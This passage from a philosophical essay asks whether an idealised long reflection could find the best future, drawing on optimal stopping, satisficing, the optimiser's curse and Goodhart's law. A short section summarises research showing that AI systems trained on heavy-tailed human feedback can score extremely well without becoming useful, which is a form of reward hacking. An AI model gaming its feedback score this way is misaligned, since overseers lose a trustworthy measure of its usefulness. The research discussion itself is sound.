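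In both cases the process stops well short of the best of 10<sup>30</sup> settings. It reaches about a fifth of the best setting's value in the exponential case and two billionths in the Pareto case. Searching further would lose more value than it could be expected to add, so following the best available policy can leave a process far short of the best option.

A civilisation that could copy what it found would have much more reason to search. Suppose it has room for 10<sup>20</sup> copies of an arrangement, and each test of a new arrangement permanently uses up the room for one copy. It decides in advance how many tests to run, then fills the remaining room with the best arrangement it has found. With the exponential distribution, it would do best to use about 2% of its room for tests, and it would get about 60% of the value achieved by a civilisation that knew the best of 10<sup>30</sup>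 arrangements from the start. With the Pareto distribution, it would do best to use a third of its room for tests, but it would still get only about four millionths of that value.

A civilisation would be right to sacrifice a third of the reachable universe to research if it was sure of the Pareto distribution, had no better method than blind search, and valued copies equally. These calculations also leave out losses from delay and the possibility that some decisions must be made before the tests are finished.

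### Settling for good enough

Using the stopping rule requires knowing what the tail of the distribution looks like, which nobody may know. The economist Herbert Simon argued that, for reasons like this, optimising is often too demanding for people. One alternative is satisficing, which means setting a standard and taking the first option that meets it.

Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, distinguishes satisficing from optimising by the reason for stopping. Someone choosing a meal in a cafeteria satisfices by taking the first one that is nutritious and tasty enough. An optimiser keeps looking until the end of the line, or until further searching is no longer worth the trouble. The two might choose the same meal, but only the optimiser has to estimate how likely a better one is.

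Schmidtz thinks satisficing is often rational because people have many goals that compete for their time. Someone who spends years looking for the perfect house neglects everything else, so they may have a better life if they buy the first one that is good enough. But he adds that the stakes are crucial. It makes sense to settle for a satisfactory toothpaste because the best one is hardly any better.

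This defence works well for many small decisions within a long reflection, such as how to organise a particular debate. It is harder to apply to the choice of the whole future, because the process has no larger project to save its effort for, and the best future could be enormously better than a satisfactory one. Searching still uses resources that could support good lives. The process therefore has reason to stop when those resources are expected to do more good elsewhere, but not simply because it has found an option that is good enough.

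*We Are Optimizers*, a philosophical critique of satisficing, uses an example from Patricia Greenspan in which someone on holiday on the Italian Riviera would be happier in Rome but stays because the Riviera is good enough. The paper supposes that seven days remain, that a day on the Riviera is worth 10 units and a day in Rome 12, and that moving takes one day and the hassle subtracts 2 units. Staying is worth 7 × 10 = 70, and moving is worth 6 × 12 − 2 = 70. Staying is reasonable, but only because moving would bring no net gain. If a thousand days remained, staying would be worth 10,000 and moving 11,986.

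An idealised process would be choosing values for a future that might last billions of years, so even a small improvement could justify a long search. It might still have to settle for a good enough option if it had no idea how likely it was to find a better one. Schmidtz suggests that people who don't know exactly what they are looking for should usually set a time limit and take the best option they have found by then. A long reflection of fixed length would work this way.

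A society using such a process could also revise its standard as it learned more. Schmidtz imagines someone who finds a satisfactory house within five minutes and concludes that they had been too pessimistic about what was available. They might then raise their standard or spend another day or two looking. Similarly, a society that went looking for something as good as common-sense utopia, and found it in the first century of a million-year reflection, would have good reason to keep looking.

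## Would an idealised process recognise the best future if it saw it?

We have assumed that a process learns exactly how good an option is by examining it. But finding a future and judging it are different tasks, and a process could fail at either. Decca Records found the Beatles but misjudged them, turning them down after an audition in 1962. A company that had never heard of the group would have missed it for the other reason.

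More searching helps if nobody has proposed the best future, but not if the process has already rejected it. Searching more also gives the process more chances to overrate a worse future. Futures may be harder to judge than to propose. Anyone can propose filling the galaxies with a new kind of mind, but it might take centuries to find out whether such minds would have good lives. In many other fields, judging is easier than finding. A computer can check a formal proof in seconds, even if mathematicians took years to find it.

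### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a process estimates the value of many options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if its estimates are right on average, the option it picks will probably be worse than estimated, because an option is more likely to rank first if the process has overrated it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect.

Suppose an idealised process estimates the value of 1,000 options and picks the one with the highest estimate. The options' values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the errors in the estimates follow the same distribution, independently of value. On average, the chosen option has an estimate of about 4.6 but a value of only about 2.3, because value and error contribute equally to a high estimate. The best of the 1,000 is worth about 3.2 on average. The process therefore tends to fall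 short of the best option, but only about 1% of the options are worth more than 2.3.

If the errors are *s* times as spread out as the values, the process gets 1/√(1 + *s*<sup>2</sup>) of what a perfect judge would get from the same options. With *s* = 1, this is 71%, however many options there are. A longer search can therefore make up for poor judgement. After 10<sup>30</sup> draws, a process with *s* = 1 would typically pick an option worth about 8.1, slightly more than the 7.9 that a perfect judge would get from 10<sup>15</sup> draws.

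The process could also use its first estimates only to make a shortlist. If it shortlisted the 100 options with the highest estimates, the best of the 1,000 would be among them about nine times in ten. It could then study those 100 more carefully.

The best option is easier to recognise if it stands out. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give results for three options with evenly spaced values and estimation errors with a standard deviation of 1. When all three options are worth the same, the chosen one looks 0.85 better than it is, on average. The process picks the best option 73% of the time when neighbouring options differ by 1, and 98% of the time when they differ by 3.

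Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which combines each estimate with what we already know about how values and errors are distributed. In the example with 1,000 options, this means halving every estimate. On average, the chosen option is then no worse than estimated, but the process still picks the same option, because halving every estimate doesn't change their order.

The adjustment can change the choice when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose a familiar kind of future has an estimated value of 3, with a standard error of 0.5, and a very strange one has an estimated value of 4, with a standard error of 2. The adjusted values are 2.4 and 0.8, so the process should prefer the familiar future. If the strange future really is worth 4, an idealised process could therefore reject the best future even though it chose correctly given what it knew. But it could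 study the strange future for longer. If the standard error fell to 0.5 and the estimate stayed at 4, the adjusted value would rise to 3.2, and the process should then prefer the strange future.

### When errors ruin the choice

Errors do far more damage if they have fatter tails than value does. The table shows what happens when a process picks the option with the highest estimated value from 10<sup>15</sup> options and its errors are independent of value. It uses the normal, exponential and Pareto distributions from the earlier comparison of short and long searches.

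| Distribution of value | Distribution of errors | Value of the best option | Value of the option picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 7.9 | 5.6 |
| Exponential | Exponential | 34.5 | 19 |
| Exponential | Pareto | 34.5 | about 1, the average |
| Pareto | Exponential | 3 × 10<sup>7</sup> | almost always the best |
| Pareto | Pareto | 3 × 10<sup>7</sup> | an even chance of the best or an ordinary one |

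*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a mathematical forum post, explains the pattern. In a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of draws at least four standard deviations above the mean are also at least five above it. A very high estimate is therefore most likely to combine a fairly high value with a fairly large error. With fat tails, one enormous draw is more likely than two large ones, so a very high estimate comes almost entirely from value or almost entirely from error. If errors have a much fatter tail than values, it nearly always comes from error, and the option picked is no better on average than one picked at random.

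El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove several results of this kind. Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. In one case, value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and errors in measuring it follow an exponential distribution. Beyond a certain point, selecting more strictly doesn't raise the average value of the option picked. If the average error is 0.1, that value stays at about 0.90, however much longer the process searches.

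Strict selection is counterproductive when errors follow a power law, the family that includes the Pareto distribution. As selection gets stricter, the expected value of the option picked rises at first, then falls sharply, and eventually returns to 0.5, the average for a random choice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, as a rough rule, that being more selective than the top 14% can already do harm when estimates and values have a correlation of 0.99. A process that picks one option out of 10<sup>15</sup> is far more selective than that.

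In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) find a similar divide for AI systems that learn from human feedback. Relaxing the limits on optimisation can make a system more and more useful if errors in the feedback have light tails, but if the tails are heavy, a system can score extremely well without becoming any more useful.

These results make it hard to combine the search objection with a claim about bad judgement. Stopping a search early loses most of the value only if value has a fat tail. But the fatter the tail, the more the best options stand out, and the less independent errors matter. In the fourth row of the table, a short search would miss nearly all the value, but a process that came across the best option would recognise it.

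An objector could reply that errors probably grow with value. Someone judging an unfamiliar mind's experiences might be wrong by a factor of three whether those experiences are mild or intense. Suppose value is lognormal with a log standard deviation of 1, and estimates are wrong by a lognormal factor with the same log standard deviation, so about a third of them are off by a factor of more than 2.7. The best of 10<sup>15</sup> options is worth about 2,800 times as much as the median option, but the process will typically pick one worth about 270 times as much. It would lose about nine-tenths of the value even though it had examined the best option.

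This is a serious loss, but the process could avoid most of it. To keep half the value in this example, it would need about two-thirds of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.6 of the truth. If it averaged the logarithms of a hundred independent estimates of each option, it would keep about 96% of the value. Averaging would not help if all hundred estimates shared the same error.

### Futures that look better than they are

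The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued in 2014 that a very wide search would pick out shared mistakes of this kind. Suppose people choose a future by inspecting possible ones. Their judgments depend on their values, but also on how they follow up first impressions and which summaries and checks they rely on. A whole future is far more complicated than any inspection, so some futures will do extremely well on inspection without being good. If people search every possible future for the one that does best, they will get the one that impresses them most. Armstrong calls such futures marketing worlds. Nobody has to design them to mislead, because they are already among the possible futures being searched.

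A search that scores futures by outward signs of happiness might favour one in which people's mouths are wired into smiles. A truly good future would score lower, because people in it would not spend all their time proving to a hypothetical inspector that they were happy. Adding more checks doesn't remove the problem, because the search will then select for futures that pass those checks too.

Armstrong proposes searching less, or stopping at something acceptable. Suppose that one future in a million is acceptable, and that one in a trillion is a marketing world, which scores higher than any acceptable future. A process that picks the highest scorer among 10<sup>15</sup> futures will almost certainly choose a marketing world, since about a thousand of those futures will be marketing worlds. If it examines only ten million futures, it will find an acceptable one more than 99.99% of the time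 and come across a marketing world in about one search in 100,000. If it takes the first future that passes inspection, as one commenter suggested to Armstrong, the chance of a marketing world is about one in a million.

But a short search also finds fewer good futures. Armstrong guesses that people would have to examine at least a trillion random futures to find good ones. In this example, a search of that length would come across a marketing world 63% of the time.

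He therefore also suggests considering only futures that people could reach through a few important decisions. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions give 2<sup>25</sup>, or about 33 million, futures to compare. These are few enough that they probably don't include a marketing world, as long as none of the decisions hands control to something that is itself trying to score well. They are also much more likely than 33 million random futures to include an acceptable one, because people chose the decisions for their importance.

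Several commenters objected that a high score doesn't necessarily make a future less likely to be good. The highest-scoring future is probably not the best one, but it needn't be worse than a random acceptable future. If the score is our best estimate of how good a future is, the highest-scoring future is still our best choice. One commenter suspected that Armstrong's preference for random acceptable futures depends on the hidden assumption that people might plausibly bring those futures about. Human values would then have helped to select them before the inspection began.

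According to the formal results, if errors have light tails and are independent of value, the commenters are right, and a higher score means a better future on average. If independent errors have fat enough tails, Armstrong is right that a random acceptable future can be better than the top scorer. But *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out that, as long as errors are independent of value, picking a high scorer is never worse on average than picking at random from all the options. Strict selection can lead to a terrible future only if the errors depend on how good the future is.

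El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which errors in estimating value average zero and have the same variance at every level of value, but have fatter tails for worse options. As the process becomes more selective, the expected value of what it picks falls without limit.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a program that recommends content to a user whose tastes gradually shift towards whatever they have already seen. The designers' measure of success underestimates this shift. Across 100,000 versions of the program, the measure correlates at 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction, but the version that scores highest on the measure has a true score of 986, while the best version has 56,539. The simulation shows that one wrong belief about how people adapt can ruin a choice among many options, and a process choosing a future would need many beliefs about how people adapt. El-Mhamdi and Hoang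 don't treat the result as compelling evidence about real systems.

It's unclear whether bad futures are easier to overrate by a large amount than good ones. Armstrong argues that the more resources go into making a future score well, the fewer are left for making it good, just as the world with the most bananas probably has no apples. But he acknowledges that making people happy may be easier than faking their happiness, since faking it also requires hiding the truth.

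Small-scale trials would make people more likely to recognise the best future, because they would be watching real lives instead of judging descriptions. If the good future consists of many copies of one arrangement, they could study a single copy thoroughly before making more. But the inhabitants' contentment would still be an unreliable guide.

Armstrong later argued, in *When Goodharting is optimal*, that some behaviour that looks like Goodhart's law is optimal. He thinks we fear such results because we know something important that we left out of the goal. The same reasoning applies to scores for futures. If people know that very high scores are often misleading, they should lower those scores until the scores reflect everything they know. Picking the future with the highest adjusted score is then the right policy. The remaining danger comes from unsuspected flaws in the inspection.

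Armstrong fears that the process will search too much, whereas the search objection is that it will search too little. A process can choose the highest-scoring of all possible futures only if it can search all of them, and according to the search objection it can't. His remedies would also make the search objection more serious. If value followed the exponential distribution and the 33 million futures were random draws, the best of them would be worth only a quarter as much as the best of 10<sup>30</sup>.

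An objector could still argue that the two worries form a dilemma, since a narrow search misses the best futures and a wide one chooses something that only looks good. This argument needs evidence about how well the process judges futures as well as how it searches for them, because a wide search is dangerous only if the process judges badly.

### Can one judge compare every kind of life?

More information would remove many errors of judgement. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995), by the philosopher Don Loeb, gives some simple cases. A thirsty person who learns that a glass contains poison no longer wants to drink from it. Someone who wants to see a man hanged changes their mind on learning that he is the defence attorney, not the accused. Such cases motivate full-information accounts of a person's good, which say that what is good for a person is whatever they would want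 for themselves if they had full information. Loeb argues against these accounts, though he agrees that our desires often improve as we learn more.

In his examples, one new fact changes one desire. Comparing entire lives is much harder. In *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) describes the ideal behind these accounts as a bird's-eye view that includes every perspective a person would have in each of their possible lives. She doubts that anyone could have such a view.

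In a review of Rosati's paper, Norlin (1995) explains its argument by contrasting two choices. Choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream leaves a person's tastes unchanged, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness also means choosing which sensibilities to develop. Fully appreciating either life requires being a certain sort of person. A judge who could appreciate both would have to change so completely between them that no stable personality would be left to prefer either.

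Rosati also objects that an ideal adviser's wishes may mean nothing to the person being advised. For example, the adviser needs empathy to understand how a tactless person's remarks hurt their friends. The tactless person may lack that empathy, and so may have no reason to care what a more empathetic self would want. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's motives include their ideals about what sort of person to be. This dispute is mainly about whether people would act on a judgement, and the search objection already assumes that they would. The problem of finding a standpoint is more relevant, because it casts doubt on the judgement itself.

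Baker, in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, goes further and argues that a perfectly rational, all-knowing being could not deliberate at all. It would already know what it was going to do, so there would be no point in deciding. Baker also cites Rosati and the philosopher David Sobel, who object that an all-knowing being could not know what it is like to be surprised or to have a new experience, and so would not know everything after all.

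These two objections are less troubling for an idealised process than for a theory that defines reasons for action by what an omniscient agent would choose. The process needs to know what each future would be like if it came about, but it doesn't need to know in advance which one it will choose. It could also leave out facts that make no difference to value. Baker notes that a theory that explains reasons this way can't rely on relevant facts alone, because it would need an account of what makes a fact relevant. A process that already has the right values can use them to decide which facts are relevant.

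Rosati's problem about standpoints becomes harder when we compare whole worlds. One world might contain solitary minds who spend their lives contemplating mathematics, and another might contain minds that merge in groups and share intense emotions. To compare these worlds from the inside, someone would have to appreciate both kinds of life, and perhaps millions of others. Even a mind that can live both ways may not be a reliable judge, because it may not experience either life as the usual inhabitants do, and its preference may depend on which life it lived last.

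Norlin replies that Rosati has not shown that such a judge is impossible, only that trying to imagine one leads to vexing problems. He adds that her arguments apply only to accounts that require a person to know everything about their options, not to those where "full information" means everything the person is capable of knowing. This narrower definition may rescue an account of what is good for one person, whose possible lives have something in common. It helps less with judging whole worlds, because what a judge can't know about an alien mind might be what makes that mind's life so good.

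A better reply for whole worlds is that people can compare them without appreciating every life they contain. If only the quality of experience matters, people might discover which physical processes produce which experiences, and then calculate the value of lives they could never imagine, just as a colour-blind physicist can measure the wavelength of light without seeing its colour. But they would have to learn this by studying minds that can report what they feel, and the resulting theory might fail for very different minds.

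They could also compare distant kinds of mind through a chain of intermediate ones. Each mind in the chain would be similar enough to its neighbours to appreciate both of their lives, so no single judge would have to understand the whole range. But errors would accumulate along the chain. If each comparison had a log standard error of 0.1, or about 10%, and the errors were independent, a chain of a hundred comparisons would have a log standard error of 1. In the lognormal example, a process with errors of that size would keep only a tenth of the value. A chain of ten comparisons would have a log standard error of about 0.32, and the process would keep about 70% of the value.

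These replies assume that there is a fact about which life is better, even if no single judge can appreciate both. If idealising subjectivism is true, there may be no such fact in that case, and a process that chose one of the two worlds would then not have misjudged them. Rosati's argument therefore supports a claim about evaluation error only if value doesn't depend on a judge's verdict and appreciating a life from the inside is the only way to learn how good it is. Some views about value may meet both conditions, but neither condition follows from the search objection.

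### What "idealised" has to include

An idealised process with the right values could still make evaluation errors. To rule them out, it would have to know what each future it considers would be like for everyone in it, compare very different lives on one scale, and know how far to trust its own estimates, including those of futures that nobody has tried. Time and freedom from pressure would help with all of this but wouldn't guarantee it. People in a long reflection might spend a million years studying minds and still rely on a theory that is wrong about the strangest ones. An AI system that predicted what improved human beings would want could make the same mistake if those human beings would make it too.

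If "idealised" includes perfect judgement, an objector can't appeal to evaluation error, but it is doubtful that humanity could set up such a process. If the word only means much better conditions than today's, the process could still make errors, and the objector would need to give some reason to think that these would be large compared with the differences between futures.

Even then, evaluation error can't support the claim that the best futures are hard to find. To test that claim, we should assume that the process would recognise the best future on examining it, and ask whether it would ever examine that future.

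## Must the search be finished before anything is decided?

Suppose the best futures depend on a kind of mind nobody has imagined, and each century there is a 1% chance somebody thinks of it. A long reflection of a thousand years has about a 10% chance of producing the idea. If society then makes one irrevocable choice, it will probably lose everything such minds would have added. But if it can still change course, it will wait about 10,000 years for the idea on average, which is 0.001% of the life of a civilisation that lasts a billion years.

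The search objection is therefore strongest against a process that ends in a single, final choice, but it could also hold against one that never ends. If the chance of someone having the idea were one in a billion per century, a billion years of searching would have only a 1% chance of success.

### Reflection without an end

Cotton-Barratt avoids the term "long reflection" because it isn't obvious to him that reflection is a distinct phase. Reflection might continue into the deep future, with people taking up new and perhaps local questions as they arise. A society settling one galaxy would not need to know the best use of all the others. Each search would be smaller, since a local question involves fewer choices.

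He expects a society that decides well to keep doing so, and compares it to extinction in that both last once they begin. But nobody yet knows everything such a society would need, so he argues against committing to any particular design now.

MacAskill provisionally lists several conditions in Forethought's essay on viatopia. Society should keep a wide variety of futures possible, help people reflect on their values, and arrange its deliberations so that better arguments win over time. It should make decisions in ways that help people achieve what they value, and these arrangements should be hard to overturn.

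Keeping options open stops the range of possible futures from shrinking while people search it, and stability gives them time. Reflection and good deliberation help them judge what they find. But nothing on the list directly leads anyone to think of a new option. Scientific knowledge probably comes closest, though MacAskill includes it in a separate list of things useful to almost any society.

A viatopia doesn't have to be certain of success. In a note to Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, a version of the same essay, MacAskill defines it more exactly as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. If a society would otherwise end up with a future worth 0.3 times as much as a best feasible one, it needs only a 29% chance of finding a best feasible future to qualify.

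In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, recorded in February 2026, MacAskill compared this approach to the convention that wrote the US Constitution. The idea is to lock in a process of deliberation, with room for experiments, rather than a particular outcome. But people who design a process for correcting moral errors may build some of their own errors into it. The Constitution, for example, barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and ruled out any earlier amendment to that clause.

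### What waiting costs

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many potential lives are lost through delay. He put the number of stars in the local supercluster of galaxies at about 10<sup>13</sup>. If a civilisation could use their energy to run simulated human minds, each century of delay would lose about 10<sup>38</sup> lives, or 10<sup>29</sup> every second. Even if it could support only biological humans, it would lose about 10<sup>14</sup> every second.

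These losses are enormous, but small compared with what would remain. Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so on a utilitarian view, cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. By roughly the same arithmetic, a ten-million-year search would be worth it if it made the eventual future 1% better.

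Delay also puts some galaxies permanently out of reach. As space expands, about three more each year become too distant for even light sent from Earth to reach them. Waiting a million years would therefore lose about three million galaxies, or 0.015% of the 20 billion that humanity could affect, so Cotton-Barratt treats the waste from delay as relatively small.

The risk of a catastrophe during the wait could matter much more than the loss of distant galaxies. A million years is 10,000 centuries. If each century had a one-in-a-million chance of ending in extinction, the total risk would be about 1%, but at one in 10,000 it would be about 63%. A society that couldn't get the risk very low would have a strong reason to hurry.

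The people who live through the wait might also object. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* asks why 500 generations would give up their own interests for descendants more distant from them in time than the builders of the pyramids are. It quotes the Russian radical Alexander Herzen, who asked whether living people should be condemned to hold up a floor for others to dance on. On a moral view that gives special weight to people who already exist, even a wait of a few centuries could be a very large sacrifice, unless people lived much longer.

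However, reflection might not take long. MacAskill thinks superintelligent AI could do so much thinking that it would be unwise to assume a viatopia must last a long time. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* cites an estimate that all humans who have ever lived performed about 10<sup>36</sup> mental operations in total. A computer the size of a planet might perform 10<sup>42</sup> per second, a million times that total. But someone would have to build the computer first, and society could commit itself to a bad future in the meantime.

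Searching also doesn't require everyone to wait. A civilisation could settle some galaxies while it kept looking for better ways to use them, and it would give up very little by setting aside one galaxy for research. The stopping rule for a single search would then apply to each local question separately, and people could reopen a question when they had a new idea. This works only if they can still change what they have done.

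### Decisions that come too early

People may have to make some large decisions before any long reflection. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* argues that ending the risk of nuclear war might require a world government, or one dominant country with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. But whether to create such a power is the sort of decision people were supposed to reflect on first. *Long reflection*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that trade-offs between reducing existential risk and keeping moral options open are pervasive. Describing safety and reflection as two separate stages may therefore make little sense.

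Claims on resources in space are another example. If one group thought the rewards of reaching other star systems first outweighed the benefits of waiting, it would have a selfish reason to leave early. Other groups would know this, so they would expect less from waiting and have more reason to leave early themselves. People could end up dividing the galaxy before anyone knew what to do with it.

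People may also create new kinds of mind before they have thought enough about which ones to create. MacAskill says in the interview that a handful of companies currently decide the character of AI systems, and that their decisions may set a precedent for superintelligence. He also expects people to hand over more and more decisions to AI advisers. If those advisers all failed to consider the same kinds of future, the people they advised might never consider them either.

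Creating a mind can be irreversible for moral reasons even when it is physically easy to undo. Suppose a civilisation fills a galaxy with people who lead good lives, then discovers a kind of mind that would lead far better ones. On most moral views, it would be wrong to kill the inhabitants to make room. The civilisation might persuade them to change or have fewer children, but it would no longer be free to use the galaxy however it judged best.

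An institution could entrench itself, too. MacAskill thinks any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral views even after reflecting and, with no equals to argue with, would be less likely to reflect well. Such a ruler could also decide which ideas people were allowed to investigate.

A few early choices can rule out the best futures while leaving an enormous number of others. Suppose the future depends on 300 yes-or-no choices, and society fixes ten of them at random before anyone has studied them. About 2 × 10<sup>87</sup> combinations remain, but the best one is among them only if all ten choices were right, a chance of one in 1,024.

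How much value society loses depends on how the choices affect value. If value is separable and every choice matters equally, five of the ten choices will be wrong on average, and the loss will be less than 2%. If each wrong choice halves the value of everything else, five wrong choices will remove 97%. If the values of the combinations are unrelated, the best remaining combination will typically be worth about 97% of the original best under the exponential distribution, but only about 3% under the Pareto distribution with exponent 2. Even if an idealised process searched the remaining combinations perfectly, it might never reveal what had been lost.

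Lock-in is a different problem from search difficulty, but it makes search difficulty more serious by giving the search a deadline. If the best options were easy to think of, the deadline might not matter.

*The Long (Self-)Correction* suggests that people aren't ready to build extremely powerful technologies and need a long process, which may not succeed, to correct their own flaws. One flaw is that they don't realise how bad they are at philosophy and long-term strategy. Waiting would avoid many early lock-ins, but only if people could stop one another from building the technologies.

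### Valuing options that nobody has thought of

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued in 1974 that the expected benefits of an irreversible decision should be adjusted for the options it removes. Suppose society can either permanently commit a galaxy to a use worth 10 units or wait a century, with a 1% chance of discovering a use worth 1,000. Waiting is worth 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 10 = 19.9 units, minus a tiny loss from the delay. Committing now therefore gives up about half the expected value, even though waiting will probably not reveal a better use.

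This calculation assumes that someone can say how likely a discovery is and how much it would be worth. Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, considers decision-makers who know their list of possibilities is incomplete but can't complete it. He illustrates this with Homer's story of Odysseus and the Sirens. Earlier sailors thought they could either sail past the Sirens' island and get home early or go around it and get home late. They didn't know the Sirens' singing would keep them there until they died.

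The sorceress Circe warns Odysseus about this, which adds a new branch to his decision tree. She then tells him that his crew could block their ears with wax, and finally that he could listen safely if they tied him to the mast. The best option was not on the original tree. Hammond calls a tree that grows in this way "enlivened", and says the new branches can grow branches of their own.

He recommends that a decision-maker analyse the tree as far as is practical, estimate the value of whatever lies beyond that point, and revise the tree between decisions. Similarly, even the strongest chess programs can analyse only a small proportion of the possible continuations, so they estimate how good a position is instead of following every game to its end.

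This is encouraging for an idealised process, because it means people could make a good decision without first finding the best future. They could choose a position from which good futures seemed likely to be reachable, and decide the rest later. But chess programs can test their estimates against huge numbers of finished games, whereas people have no finished futures to test theirs against. Hammond's method needs an estimate of how valuable the unknown branches are but does not provide one, so two equally careful people could disagree completely about how much to sacrifice to keep an option open.

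### Can people search by thought alone?

Critics of the long reflection worry that a society that stopped acting would also get worse at thinking. In the past, groups that badly misunderstood the world lost wars or failed to feed themselves, and businesses that misjudged their customers lost money. Without these pressures, ideas might spread mostly because they were enjoyable to believe or useful for attacking rivals. If the economy also stopped growing, people could gain only at one another's expense, and might use moral arguments mainly to win disputes over resources.

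One historical example that supports this worry is Japan, which largely closed itself to the outside world from the 1630s to the 1850s and, according to the critics, did not use its isolation to make any great advance. But the example is not clear-cut, because the Japanese surgeon Hanaoka Seishū operated on a patient under general anaesthesia in 1804, nearly forty years before surgeons in the West used ether.

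The critics argue that discovering moral truths may also depend on such pressures, although winning a war doesn't show that the winners are good. They say practical work trains habits that philosophy also needs, such as following an argument to an unwelcome conclusion. They add that some moral truths may be connected to facts about, for instance, what happens when people are free or fall in love.

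*Reflecting on the Long Reflection* doubts that philosophers would do better work if they were cut off from the world. Thucydides hoped to write a history that would last for all time, but he could not have written it without living through the Peloponnesian War. The essay adds that philosophers in a long reflection would not be cut off anyway. If Aristotle defended slavery because his society depended on it, they might defend whatever their own society depended on, such as creating and destroying trillions of conscious AI systems.

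These criticisms are strongest against a process of reflection in which people do little except talk. MacAskill's version includes different cultures, social experiments and fairly free migration, so it lets people learn by acting. It also doesn't clearly require an end to economic growth, although a ban on settling space would eventually limit growth. The pressures the critics value are unreliable guides too. A society can win wars because it is cruel, and the ideas that help it win may be the ones that careful reflection should reject.

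### A pause that nobody can end

Hanson objects to the power needed to enforce a long reflection. He points out that many small choices are correlated across people and over time, and that within a few decades they can add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics. He thinks a body able to do this would deserve to be called a world government.

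He also argues that people would get used to a static world and come to think of it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal to end it, and the regime might last forever.

A permanent pause could lose far more value than a long one. On a linear view, a civilisation that never left Earth would miss out on almost all the value it could have created. A 1% chance that the pause never ended would therefore reduce the future's expected value by about 1%, more than sixty times the reduction from the galaxies lost in a million-year delay.

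Some defenders reply that even a permanent reflection would be better than extinction or a future shaped entirely by economic competition. That may be true, but it doesn't show that a permanent reflection would be close to the best possible future. They also point out that most societies changed slowly before the Industrial Revolution, so people may tolerate a static world better than Hanson expects. This makes a pause seem more bearable, but it also makes it more plausible that the pause would never end.

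Ord's reply is more promising. In *The Precipice*, he guesses that the bare minimum of binding international constraints would be the best way to keep humanity safe, and he warns that a world government could lock in bad values. He asks people to be confident in their broad aims before each bold and potentially irreversible action, not to stop changing altogether. Hanson would answer that ordinary changes are often irreversible in practice. They would then disagree about how many kinds of change a society must prevent to keep its best options open. It might need to prevent only a few, such as conquest and permanent claims to other galaxies.

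If the pause's restrictions expired every century unless most people voted to renew them, a small group couldn't use a veto to keep them forever. But one careless vote could then start an irreversible race into space.

### Search by trial

People may be unable to find some goods by thought alone, however long they think. Hammond discusses the philosopher L. A. Paul's idea of a transformative experience. Some experiences teach people things they could not have learned in any other way, and some also change what people care about most. Paul's examples include having a child, emigrating and fighting in a war. Hammond thinks an enlivened decision tree can represent an experience that only teaches something new. He is more cautious about experiences that change who a person is, which he says pose serious conceptual challenges for decision theory.

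If people can discover some ways of life only by living others, they can't list all the options in advance. Suppose the best way of life is the last in a chain of ten, and only people who have lived one can imagine the next. If people started with the first and only deliberated, they would never get beyond the second, but if they tried each for a century, they would reach the last within a thousand years.

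The political philosopher Robert Nozick described a "meta-utopia" in which many communities pursue different ideals, people can leave whenever they wish, and no community can impose its ideal on others. MacAskill mentions it as one possible form of viatopia, along with his own "morally exploratory world" and the writer Scott Alexander's similar idea of an archipelago. In MacAskill's version, the best societies win out over time because people freely choose them.

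Variety also makes it less likely that everyone will get stuck in the same place. In the earlier example with 16 interacting choices, there were 296 combinations that no single change could improve. If a community that improved one choice at a time were equally likely to end at any of them, it would have a one in 296 chance of finding the best. But if a thousand communities started from different places, there would be about a 97% chance that at least one of them found it, and the others could then copy it.

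But trials are slow. A thousand communities that each tried a new way of life every century would complete only 100,000 trials in 10,000 years, while a billion reflection processes could examine 10<sup>15</sup> options in 12 days. If the options' values followed the exponential distribution and both methods drew options at random, the best option found by trials would be worth only about a third as much as the best found by reflection. Trials are better when people can't find or judge an option by thought alone. A sensible process would use thought to choose what to try, and use the results to improve its thinking.

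Free choice is an imperfect way to judge the results. A community that has no children might seem slightly happier than its neighbour and attract many migrants, but it would die out if the neighbour stopped raising people who would move there. Migration also provides no evidence about the preferences of minds that don't exist yet.

A trial might also be irreversible for the people who take part in it. If a way of life changes their values so much that they never want to leave, they are in the same position as the sailors on the Sirens' island, even if nothing stops them from leaving. Odysseus heard the singing and still got home because he had told his crew beforehand to ignore his orders. Communities could take similar precautions, such as having some members stay outside the experiment and compare the results. But it would be hard to decide whether those who wanted to stay had been trapped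 or had discovered something good, and nobody can arrange a way back for a mind that the experiment created.

So a process that permits varied and mostly reversible trials should find more good futures than one that only deliberates. An objector who accepts this would have to argue that discoveries would still come too slowly or irreversible choices too soon. Such a process might also fall short if it never makes a permanent commitment. Some goods may depend on giving up the option of turning back, as the value of a marriage can depend on both partners regarding it as permanent. One reader of MacAskill's essay suggested that society should perhaps never settle on a final answer and always stay open to becoming better. If the best futures require permanent commitments, such a society would miss them even if it knew what they were.

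## Would any other way of choosing find better futures?

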